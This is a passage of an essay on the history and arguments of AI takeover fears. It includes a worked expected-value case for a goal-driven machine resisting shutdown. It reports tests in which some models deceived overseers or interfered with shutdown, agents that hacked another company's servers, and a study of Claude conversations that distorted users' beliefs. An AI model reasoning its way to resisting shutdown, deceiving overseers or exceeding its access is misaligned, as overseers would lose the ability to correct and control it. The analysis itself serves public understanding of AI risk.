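2. The machine plans. It predicts how its actions will affect the world, itself included, and picks the one with the highest expected number of digits. An ordinary program for calculating pi does nothing of the kind.
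3. Nothing else it values outweighs the digits, such as obeying people or leaving them unharmed.
4. It could calculate more digits with computers and electricity that people want for other purposes.
5. People will stop it sooner or later, and it can predict this.
6. It has a good enough chance of preventing them.

The chance of success a machine needs for resistance to be the better choice depends on what it would get by cooperating. Suppose people intend to switch it off after a year. If it resists and succeeds, it will run for a thousand years, and if it fails, they will switch it off at once. Measured in years of calculation, cooperating is worth 1 and resisting is worth 1,000q, where q is the probability of success. Resisting is the better choice if q is more than 0.001. If people intended to run the machine for 900 years, q would have to be more than 0.9.

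Now suppose the designers made the machine count disobedience as a loss of 100 years of calculation. The attempt would then be worth 1,000q − 100, and q, the chance of success, would have to be more than 0.101. This is a great improvement, but when the goal is endless, a large enough gain outweighs any fixed penalty. If the machine found a way to run for a million years, a q of about 0.0001 would be enough.

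The designers could prevent the conflict by giving the machine a limited goal. If the company asks for a trillion digits and the machine can finish them in a week, the machine gains almost nothing by fighting to run for longer. Bostrom warns that even a limited goal may not be completely safe. A machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count. But it would do this only if rechecking didn't interfere with anything else it valued, so a fairly weak preference against doing so would be enough to stop it.

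None of the six assumptions is far-fetched, and companies have good reasons to make some of them true, since they want machines that plan. A firm might easily tell a machine to increase profits without saying by how much, though hardly anyone has a use for endless digits of pi. The third assumption is the hardest to judge because it depends on how well alignment works. But all six have to be true of the same machine, so anyone who is nearly certain of the conclusion has to be nearly certain of each assumption.

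### Whether a machine would have to want power

A common objection is that people who fear machine dominance are projecting human vices onto machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a 2018 essay that natural selection gave people their drives to dominate others and gather resources, and that a superintelligence would not necessarily share them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that there is no reason to build robots with a drive for self-preservation, and that AI would have no desire to take control.

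This is a good reply to Čapek's play, whose robots rebel out of contempt, but not to Bostrom, who agrees with it. He warns against treating machines as if they had human passions, and writes that an artificial mind need not value survival for its own sake. The machine in the pi example doesn't want to dominate anyone. It takes control because that lets it calculate more digits.

LeCun might answer that sensible engineers will not build a machine with an endless goal and no moral constraints. Pinker similarly argues that a culture of safety in engineering will prevent such accidents. This objection is better than the one about evolution because it addresses the assumptions the conclusion depends on. It is also less comforting, because it requires every important developer to be careful and to succeed.

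Philosophers have found a different weakness, in the step from "power would be useful" to "the machine will seek it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an existential risk needs a strong form of the convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Money, for example, helps with almost anything a person might want to do, but few people rob banks to get it. A defender of Bostrom can reply that conscience and the police stop them, and that a machine might have no conscience and no police to fear. That may be true, but the reply relies on the third and sixth assumptions, and the fact that power is useful doesn't support either of them.

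Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may not help much with prediction, because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power unless we know what it wants. A large fortune and the command of an army are both forms of power, but the pi machine might have little use for the army. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can have both the fortune and the army doesn't need to choose between them. If he is right, the claim is least informative about the machines people can study now.

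Researchers have tested present-day models by staging conflicts, such as one between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown. In some tests, some models have deceived the people in charge or interfered with the shutdown. Many others have complied, and the results depend a good deal on the model and the exact wording of its instructions. Such conflicts have also occurred outside staged tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked another company's servers.

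Omohundro predicted such behaviour, but it may not have the cause he gave. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a century of stories like Čapek's about machines that turn on their makers. A model that resists a shutdown may be reasoning that it can't finish its task if it is off, or it may be imitating those stories. If it is imitating them, Pinker's objection is weaker, because machines could pick up the habits of evolved creatures by imitation. The two explanations also call for different remedies, since changing the stories in the training data might help with imitation but not with resistance that a model had reasoned its way to.

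### Losing influence by degrees

People could also lose control without any machine trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a more important reason is that these systems can't run without human work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. Labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output. If machines do the work more cheaply, the money stops going to people like her, and businesses have less reason to supply what she wants.

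This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that requires a person to check every decision will lose business to a firm that doesn't. Young people will not spend years training for work they expect machines to take over, so employers will find fewer trained people and turn to machines sooner. Butler told the same story about mill owners, except that the new machines can also do the owners' thinking.

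Governments depend on people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers tend to need their citizens less and listen to them less. The same might happen with a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. Gubrud had worried about armies that never refuse an order. That worry also applies to a police force, which could use AI to predict a protest and prevent it.

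They extend the argument to culture. An idea that ruins the people who believe it usually dies out with them, but if machines write and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could spread even if it ruined its believers. One example, which did only slight harm, is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and their writing became training data for later models. Models from other companies will now adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting, though nobody planned for the character to spread.

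Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed the machines' profits and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They might live very well and lose only their say in what happens, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that machines could use more profitably. Unlike Butler's machines, which needed the people they kept as livestock, neither the machines nor the state in this scenario would need people.

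The gradual route avoids most of the objections to Bostrom because it doesn't require an endless goal or a machine that plans far ahead. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems together, which leaves engineers no single machine to correct. Every system might do exactly what its owner asked, so better alignment in the usual sense would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

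It is less clear that machines would end up in charge. If people own machines that obey them, the owners would seem to rule everyone else, which is bad but is not machine dominance. The reply is that the owners would lose control too, because AI systems would do too much, too fast, for anyone to oversee. This is Wiener's bottle factory problem on the scale of a whole economy. How serious it is depends on whether people can use some AI systems to check others, and whether they can trust the ones doing the checking.

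The comparison with oil is also less decisive than it seems, because Norway found a great deal of oil in 1969 and is still a democracy. Norway had strong institutions before the oil arrived, and its government kept taxing ordinary workers, so it never became as independent of its citizens as a fully automated state would be. Still, its example suggests that countries that already have working elections may be more likely to stay democratic than the theory implies.

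Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. In his view, people would notice, argue and organise. They might even react before the process began, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can empty it in a day. Jedlička calls the upheaval that such expectations could cause a "social singularity", and he thinks the most serious disruptions may come from it as well as from AI itself.

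Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This shows that resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that resistance would be weak. Timing matters a lot, because a strike only works while somebody needs the strikers. People have the most power to resist at the beginning, when they have lost the least and have the least reason to be angry. If Jedlička is right that people will react to the expectation of a loss, they may act in time.

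*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the first stages of this handover. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude wrote an entire personal message, which the user apparently sent word for word. In others, it encouraged people who believed they were being persecuted. Such exchanges became more common over time, and users rated them higher than other conversations.

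The ratings are the most worrying part because they fit the idea that people give up influence when doing so is pleasant or convenient. But Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for harm, and a person who lets Claude write an awkward letter to her sister may have freely decided that Claude writes better letters. Letting Claude write a letter is also very different from losing control of a government.

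### What has happened to work

The gradual route also depends on machines being able to replace people at work, and the evidence on this has changed quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on real freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test has 240 projects worth an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

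In October 2025 the best AI agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for the newest version. The next-best models in Anthropic's comparison scored about 21%.

This is stronger evidence than a high score on an exam, because somebody once paid for each of these projects. But a customer who gets four good results out of ten still has to find out which four, and that takes time and often expertise. A freelance project also comes with a clear brief and ends when the work is handed over, while most jobs include deciding what needs doing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, none of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.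 On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

Mass displacement had not appeared in the employment figures by 2025, and employment as a whole had continued to grow. But researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that year that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13%, relative to other workers, since late 2022.

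That growth is good evidence that AI had not yet made human workers unnecessary, but weaker evidence about the next ten years, because firms take time to reorganise and the models that now do well on freelance projects did not exist then. Employment totals also don't show whether people with jobs are earning less.

Testing the theory this way is also difficult because wages should rise at first whether it is right or wrong. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines make people more productive, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision.

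## Books, chess matches and famous warnings bring the idea into the news, 1988 to 2021

Before the late 1980s, most people who knew the idea that machines would surpass humans had met it in fiction or in an occasional magazine article such as Darrach's. I. J. Good had published his argument in a series for computer specialists. Later, popular books, a chess match and warnings from famous people brought the idea to a wider public, mostly through the news.

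News reports frame a subject by selecting and emphasizing details that suggest what it is about and how to judge it. Reporters have mostly framed advanced AI as a contest with people, an uprising against them, a threat to make them obsolete, or a prophecy. Readers will ask who is ahead in a contest or whether to trust a prophet, which is not quite the same as asking whether the argument is sound.

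### Heirs and conquerors

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. He started with the retina, because he knew from his work on robot vision roughly how much calculation it takes to pick out edges and movement in a picture. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got about ten trillion calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030.

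He was too cautious about the hardware. In 2020 Microsoft began selling a $500 games console that could do twelve trillion calculations per second. But the console was no closer to thinking than its predecessor, so anyone who predicts human-level machines because the hardware is powerful enough also needs a reason to expect the right software.

Moravec looked forward to what would follow. He saw robots as humanity's children and thought people should be content to let them inherit the world, as parents do. He expected that anyone who wanted to go along could have their mind copied into a machine. Parents can usually count on their children to care about them, but whether machines would care about people is in dispute at step 5 of the argument. A reporter can cover a book like this as a prophecy without deciding whether it is true, because the story is that a robotics expert believes it.

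Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was more pessimistic in *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World* (1997). He argued that businesses would keep automating because it was profitable, and that armies would give their weapons more autonomy because their rivals did. Machines might not intend to take over at first, but any that changed themselves toward a "will to survive" would be harder to turn off. This repeats Butler's idea of selection and has the same weakness, because people still decide which machines to keep.

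According to the blurb of Warwick's book, robots already had the brain power of insects, would have that of cats within five years, and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. Nobody had built a robot with a cat's abilities by 2002. John Durant, reviewing the book in the New Statesman, replied that computers were "not threats to us, but rather expressions of our power". He also cited a passage in which Warwick suggested that Deep Blue had shown Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 chess match that it was the better player, and had then deliberately let him win the match.

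Warwick's subtitle had already framed the subject as an uprising, and New Scientist continued the theme by heading its review "Hasta la vista, babies", after a catchphrase from *Terminator 2*. The review came out on 10 May 1997, the day before Kasparov lost the rematch.

### "The Brain's Last Stand"

IBM set up a press room for 90 people at the match in Manhattan but ended up accrediting more than 300. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, most of them covered the match as man versus machine, with Kasparov defending the honour of mankind. Newsweek's cover line was "The Brain's Last Stand". In the online magazine Slate that week, Saletan (1997) sorted the reactions into twenty kinds and described "Computers are conquering us" as the crudest and most common. This was a columnist's impression, not a count, but Schaeffer and Plaat, who are computer scientists, had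 a similar impression and complained that the press had created "the false image of a technological monster".

Chess is easy to present as a contest between humans and machines because it has a score and a champion. Even Sports Illustrated's *Technology Tangled Up in Blue* (1997) reported on Kasparov's match against Deep Blue. But this framing treats one man's defeat as everyone's. Most readers already couldn't have beaten Kasparov, or even a good chess program on a home computer, and they hadn't felt conquered by either.

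The second game frightened people more than the final score did. Deep Blue passed up a queen move that won material and played a quiet bishop move that kept its advantage without giving Kasparov anything in return. Kasparov found the move so hard to believe that he suggested a person might have made it. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), saw the real significance of the match in how the machine played rather than in the outcome. In a passage quoted in Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018), he wrote that it had won "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." and that this human style of play was new.

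Schaeffer and Plaat gave a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes on the move instead of its usual three. It searched further along the line that began with the queen move and found that Kasparov would get a good deal back for the material he lost, so it searched for a better move. The move it chose was still strong, but this explanation undermines the inference that a program that plays like a person is becoming like one, since Deep Blue had reached a human-looking move by examining some 200 million positions a second.

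Some people interpreted the match differently at the time. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, insisted that the contest was between one outstanding man and the men who had programmed the computer, not between man and machine, as EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* reports. The Christian Science Monitor's *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov* called the news from the match good because people and machines could improve each other. A Los Angeles Times editorial asked whether Deep Blue could get a joke or contemplate justice. Saletan answered that nobody wins a promotion by contemplating justice, and that AT&T had eliminated 85% of its telephone operators with the help of computers less intelligent than the operators. His reply presents the threat as machines making people obsolete, which fits the evidence better than talk of conquest because replacing an operator does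 not require general intelligence.

According to Saletan, IBM spent about $5 million on the machine and the match, and marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million. The head of IBM's team insisted that the victory showed "what technology can do for man". That was probably a fair description of the company's business, but the 300 reporters came for the drama of a human playing against a machine.

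DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compares this match with Deep Blue's 1997 chess match against Garry Kasparov and finds that DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo differently, as a cooperative, transparent and unhuman kind of AI from which people could learn. In both matches, a machine beat a famous champion at a board game in front of the world's press. How a machine is presented therefore depends partly on what the company wants to sell and what journalists have written before, as well as on what the machine did.

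### From Wired to the front page

In April 2000 the technology magazine Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Two years earlier Joy had met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and left with part of a book that Kurzweil was writing. He was struck by one passage's argument that people might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until everyone depended on them too much to switch them off. Joy then learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose home-made bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. He still thought the argument deserved an answer.

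Joy worried about weapons at least as much as about the human obsolescence suggested by the essay's title. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would one day let small groups do comparable damage with little more than knowledge, because the products of these technologies could copy themselves. He proposed giving up certain lines of research altogether. Gubrud had already pointed out the difficulty with this in the case of states, each of which will be afraid to stop while others go on. In a well-known reply, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had described technology racing ahead while society stood still, when people argue about new technologies, regulate them and sometimes refuse to buy them.

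Most of Joy's ideas were already in print, some of them in Moravec's books, which he quoted. The essay became news largely because Joy had become rich by building computers, which made his warning about them harder to dismiss than a novelist's. However, his career gave him no special knowledge of what robots would be like in 2050.

Kurzweil's own bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He expected people to merge with the machines, so that by then most of our intelligence would no longer be biological. This would address the fear of machine dominance because people and machines would no longer be separate. It works only if the merged being is still the original person, which is far from obvious if it keeps her memories but thinks mostly with parts a company supplied. The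 press treated Kurzweil as a prophet, sometimes mockingly. In February 2011 Time's cover announced "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

In February 2009 a panel of AI researchers convened by Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of their field. In July the New York Times reported on the meeting on its front page, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) quotes the story's opening, which described researchers "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" who were debating limits on work that might lead to a loss of human control. The panel's own report, published in August, described its members as sceptical on the whole about an intelligence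 explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The researchers did discuss the worry, so the headline wasn't false, but readers would hardly have guessed that most of them did not share it.

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". One of the other three was Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, but the headline named only Hawking. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His reason was essentially Good's intelligence explosion, and he added that people evolve too slowly to keep up.

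Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", which MIT Technology Review's *Fearsome Machines* (2017) includes in its history of the subject. He also said that if he had to guess, our biggest existential threat was "probably" AI. The Guardian's headline, "Elon Musk: artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat", left out both qualifications. In the same talk Musk suggested that governments might need to regulate AI.

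### Why the picture was always the Terminator

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its defences. Skynet becomes self-aware, decides that people are a threat to it and starts a nuclear war, then hunts down the survivors with robots. One of these is the Terminator, a red-eyed metal skeleton covered in human flesh.

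Before *The Terminator*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) had already shown an American defence computer taking over the world, with the help of its Soviet counterpart. But newspapers illustrate articles about AI with the Terminator's metal skull rather than stills from *Colossus*, probably because Colossus is a roomful of equipment. HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is more famous, but audiences see him only as a red light. AI is software and has no particular appearance, so picture editors have to show something else, and a metal skull frightens even people who haven't seen the film. Regular sequels also helped, with at least one in every decade from the 1990s to the 2010s. The skull that came to represent superintelligence belongs to a soldier of Skynet, the story's actual superintelligence, which has no face.

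By 1997, a reference to *The Terminator* was almost expected in coverage of intelligent machines. The New York Times wrote that Deep Blue "never agonized, was never tired, never showed joy or disappointment", and Saletan, in his catalogue of reactions, listed this under "Requisite cultural reference: The Terminator". In 2019 the BBC's Sam Shead found that news outlets had often illustrated stories about fairly small advances with stills from the films. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio complained to him that the films gave a picture inconsistent with how people build AI systems. In a British survey, *Scary Robots*, 25% of respondents thought that AI meant robots, a confusion that this imagery may have encouraged.

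The Terminator is a misleading illustration of the argument because it shows a machine that wakes up and seeks dominance by force, driven by something like fear or hatred. None of the six assumptions behind the pi machine requires a body, an emotion or an awakening. Hawking tried to correct the picture in 2015 by saying that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He explained that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without having anything against ants. The film also leaves out the gradual route, because a society slowly delegating its decisions is hard to dramatise. It helps sceptics too, since they can dismiss the whole argument by pointing out that it sounds like a film.

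Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, argues that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist, but that people need evocative stories to enter the debate about such a complex technical subject. This seems right about Hawking's anthill analogy, which conveys the argument in one sentence, but less so about pictures of metal skulls, which don't clearly teach readers anything.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

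Frightening headlines and covers are easy to find, but measuring how common they were requires counting the other articles too. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the Asilomar meeting, and Ethan Fast did this with New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016.

Fast and Horvitz extracted every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million articles, over 8,000 paragraphs in all. They paid three people 15 cents each to read each paragraph. The annotators rated how closely it related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, both on five-point scales. They also ticked any hopes and concerns they found in it from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz then discarded the paragraphs that weren't about AI and grouped the rest by article and year.

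The number of articles about AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not say why it rose, but noted that the rise followed new successes with neural networks and the front-page story about Asilomar. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one, yet the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Hopes for AI in healthcare also grew. Concern about AI's effect on work became more common and optimism about it less so. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became rarer.

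The two main results are compatible, because the share of articles that mention a fear can more than triple, from 2% to 7%, while 93% still don't mention it.

The result about loss of control is the less reliable of the two. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Their "1980s" cover only 1986 to 1989, so the baseline for the tripling must come from very few articles.

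They also counted a paragraph as expressing a fear if only one of its three readers thought so. To justify this rule, they checked the paragraphs about military uses of AI by hand. About a fifth of those with at least one vote were false alarms. Requiring two votes removed all the false alarms but lost 41% of the genuine cases, and requiring three lost 82%. The one-vote rule appeared to miss nothing, but they had checked only paragraphs that at least one reader had marked, so they could not have found any it missed. They also did not check whether the false-alarm rate was the same for loss of control. If it was, about 45 of the 231 mentions are mistakes.

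Such mistakes would distort the trend little if they were equally common in every year. There is some reason to think they were, since people hired for the same study judged both the old and the new paragraphs. A bigger problem is that an article could count as expressing a fear it only mentioned, even if it quoted Musk on the demon and then spent ten paragraphs disagreeing with him.

The ratio of optimistic to pessimistic articles rests on far more data, but it ignores how strongly positive or negative each article is. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint, so a mildly positive item about a robot vacuum cleaner counted as much as a front-page story about the end of human control. Readers agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

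Coverage in one newspaper may also not reflect what the public thinks, so Fast and Horvitz looked for the same trend elsewhere. They trained a program on the annotated paragraphs to recognise the fear of losing control, then ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit. The fear followed a similar course there. This gives the newspaper finding some support, but Reddit's users spend much of their time discussing the news, so their posts are not independent evidence.

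It may seem odd that hopes and fears grew together. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, offer a way to understand it. They surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

| Hope | The fear that goes with it |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
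| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others through AI | Uprising: AI turning against us |

A story falls on the hopeful or the fearful side of the table depending on whether people keep control of the machine. "Dominance" means that some people use machines to rule others, and in the Skynet story they lose control of such a machine. Kurzweil and his critics disagree about the first row. If control separates each hope from its matching fear, a more capable machine makes both more believable, so better technology should bring more of each. The figures for work don't fit this pattern, because the fear grew while the hope shrank. Cave and Dihal's survey covers what people have imagined and doesn't measure how often newspapers printed it.

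### Products in Britain, disappointment in America

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen published by the Reuters Institute in Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. According to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the products ranged from running shoes to sex robots, and industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, outnumbered government sources by six to one. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, though some of these may have been about his company's self-driving cars rather than his warnings about AI.

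The same team later argued in *What to expect when you’re expecting robots* that the coverage had created an expectation of "pseudo-artificial general intelligence". Although no article claimed that one machine could do everything, a reader who saw separate stories saying that AI would detect cancer, save energy and deliver coffee might conclude that a single thing called AI could solve nearly any problem. In 1957, Simon had invited his audience to draw the same kind of conclusion from separate programs. If the team is right, ordinary business news may have done more than any prediction to make general intelligence seem close.

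A later study found a very different mood in American newspapers. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The most common cost, mentioned in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to human existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and when they did appear, someone was usually criticising them as unrealistic.

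Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product being described, 71% stressed the benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited no such people. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers writing about their own systems as having a stake.

In this sample the New York Times stressed costs slightly more often than benefits, by 43% to 38%. Fast and Horvitz had found the same newspaper optimistic, but the two studies measured different things, and an article can complain that a chatbot is clumsy without predicting doom. The year studied also fell in a lull between a 2019 peak in the three papers' coverage of AI and a new surge in 2023. Because the study covers only three elite newspapers in that lull, it doesn't show how television or the tabloids covered AI, or what the same papers would have printed in the month after Musk's speech.

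### Whether fear dominated the news

In *Artificial Stupidity*, Falk (2020) wrote that public debate suffered from "Frankenstein Syndrome", and that fears of superintelligence "dominate the public imagination". His evidence came not from newspapers but from bestsellers, the celebrities who praised them and the success of Marvel's superhero films, in which intelligent machines regularly threaten the universe.

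The studies that counted articles all suggest otherwise. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, one of the researchers behind the British study, reviews the wider research, including a survey of thirty published studies. Most of those studies found largely positive coverage with an economic framing. The studies use different methods, and some share the weaknesses of Fast and Horvitz's, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Before ChatGPT, fear was a small part of the news about AI, though its share probably grew between the 1980s and 2016.

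Alarm did dominate the stories that people remember, though none of the studies asked ordinary readers what had stayed with them. Nielsen reports that computer scientists and technologists complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". They had reason to be sensitive, but they also followed the subject more closely than almost anyone, and they still misjudged the balance of what the papers printed. A British newspaper reader in 2018 was much more likely to come across a new AI product than a killer robot, although killer robots were also the subject of a six-film series. The covers and headlines that later writers quote are nearly all alarming, and a count that gives every article the same weight will understate their influence.

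## ChatGPT, the public letters and the effect of coverage on opinion, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Newspaper readers had read about a machine beating Kasparov at chess, but they could try ChatGPT themselves on everyday tasks, such as writing a wedding speech or a letter to the tax office. It was also easy to overrate, because a person who writes fluently about tax usually knows something about it, while ChatGPT wrote just as fluently when it was wrong.

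Over the next year, the people making the argument for fearing machines changed much more than the argument itself. In 2014 the best-known warnings had come from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. By the end of 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a warning about extinction, and the president of the European Commission had read it out to the European Parliament. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, had also agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park that AI might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

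### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

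The letter put its case as four questions: whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The verbs in the third question range from displacement ("obsolete") to dominance or extinction ("replace"). People who feared only for their jobs could therefore sign alongside people who expected everyone to die, which helps with collecting signatures but makes it harder to say what the signatories believed.

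By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Musk, Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Omohundro, who had described the chess robot, signed too, as did George Dyson, who had borrowed the title of Butler's letter for a book. Pranksters had signed an early version in the name of Xi Jinping. Several researchers at DeepMind signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

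*A temporary pause on training extra large language models*, a blog post at the City University of New York, described the letter as warning of "potentially apocalyptic scenarios" and gave its questions about replacement and loss of control as examples. A writer who wants to show that the letter is alarming will naturally leave out its questions about propaganda and unemployment, which are not apocalyptic, and readers will then think the letter is more extreme than it is.

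No major laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that many company leaders had privately wanted to, but that none could stop alone while its rivals carried on. He is not a neutral witness, but he described the same problem Gubrud had seen between states, and his account supports the part of step 5 about owners' incentives. Tegmark still considered the letter a success because politicians had begun to pay attention.

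### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had worked on neural networks since 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton then tweeted that he had not left in order to criticise Google, CNN reported.

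*'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), an article in Fortune, emphasizes misuse. Its headline quotes Hinton on "bad actors", and the article describes his fear that people would no longer be able to tell what was true. His views on timing and control, which appear further down, matter most to the older argument about machine dominance. Hinton had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He also thought computers might soon have ideas for improving themselves, and said companies should not build much larger models until they understood whether they could control them.

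Hinton changed his mind partly because he had come to suspect that what happens inside these systems is better than what happens in a brain. In other interviews that spring, he explained that thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and then share them almost at once. Hinton was describing existing machines, but Turing had made the same point in 1951 about imagined ones that would converse to sharpen their wits.

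Hinton's warning carried more weight than Bill Joy's had in 2000, because he had helped invent the kind of machine he was warning about. That makes him a good witness on how such machines learn and how fast they might improve, but less of an authority on whether governments would control them or employers would replace staff with them. His resignation also gave the warning credibility that an argument alone could not, since people reasonably take a warning more seriously when the speaker gives something up to make it, although at 75 he was giving up less than a younger man would have.

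### One sentence on extinction

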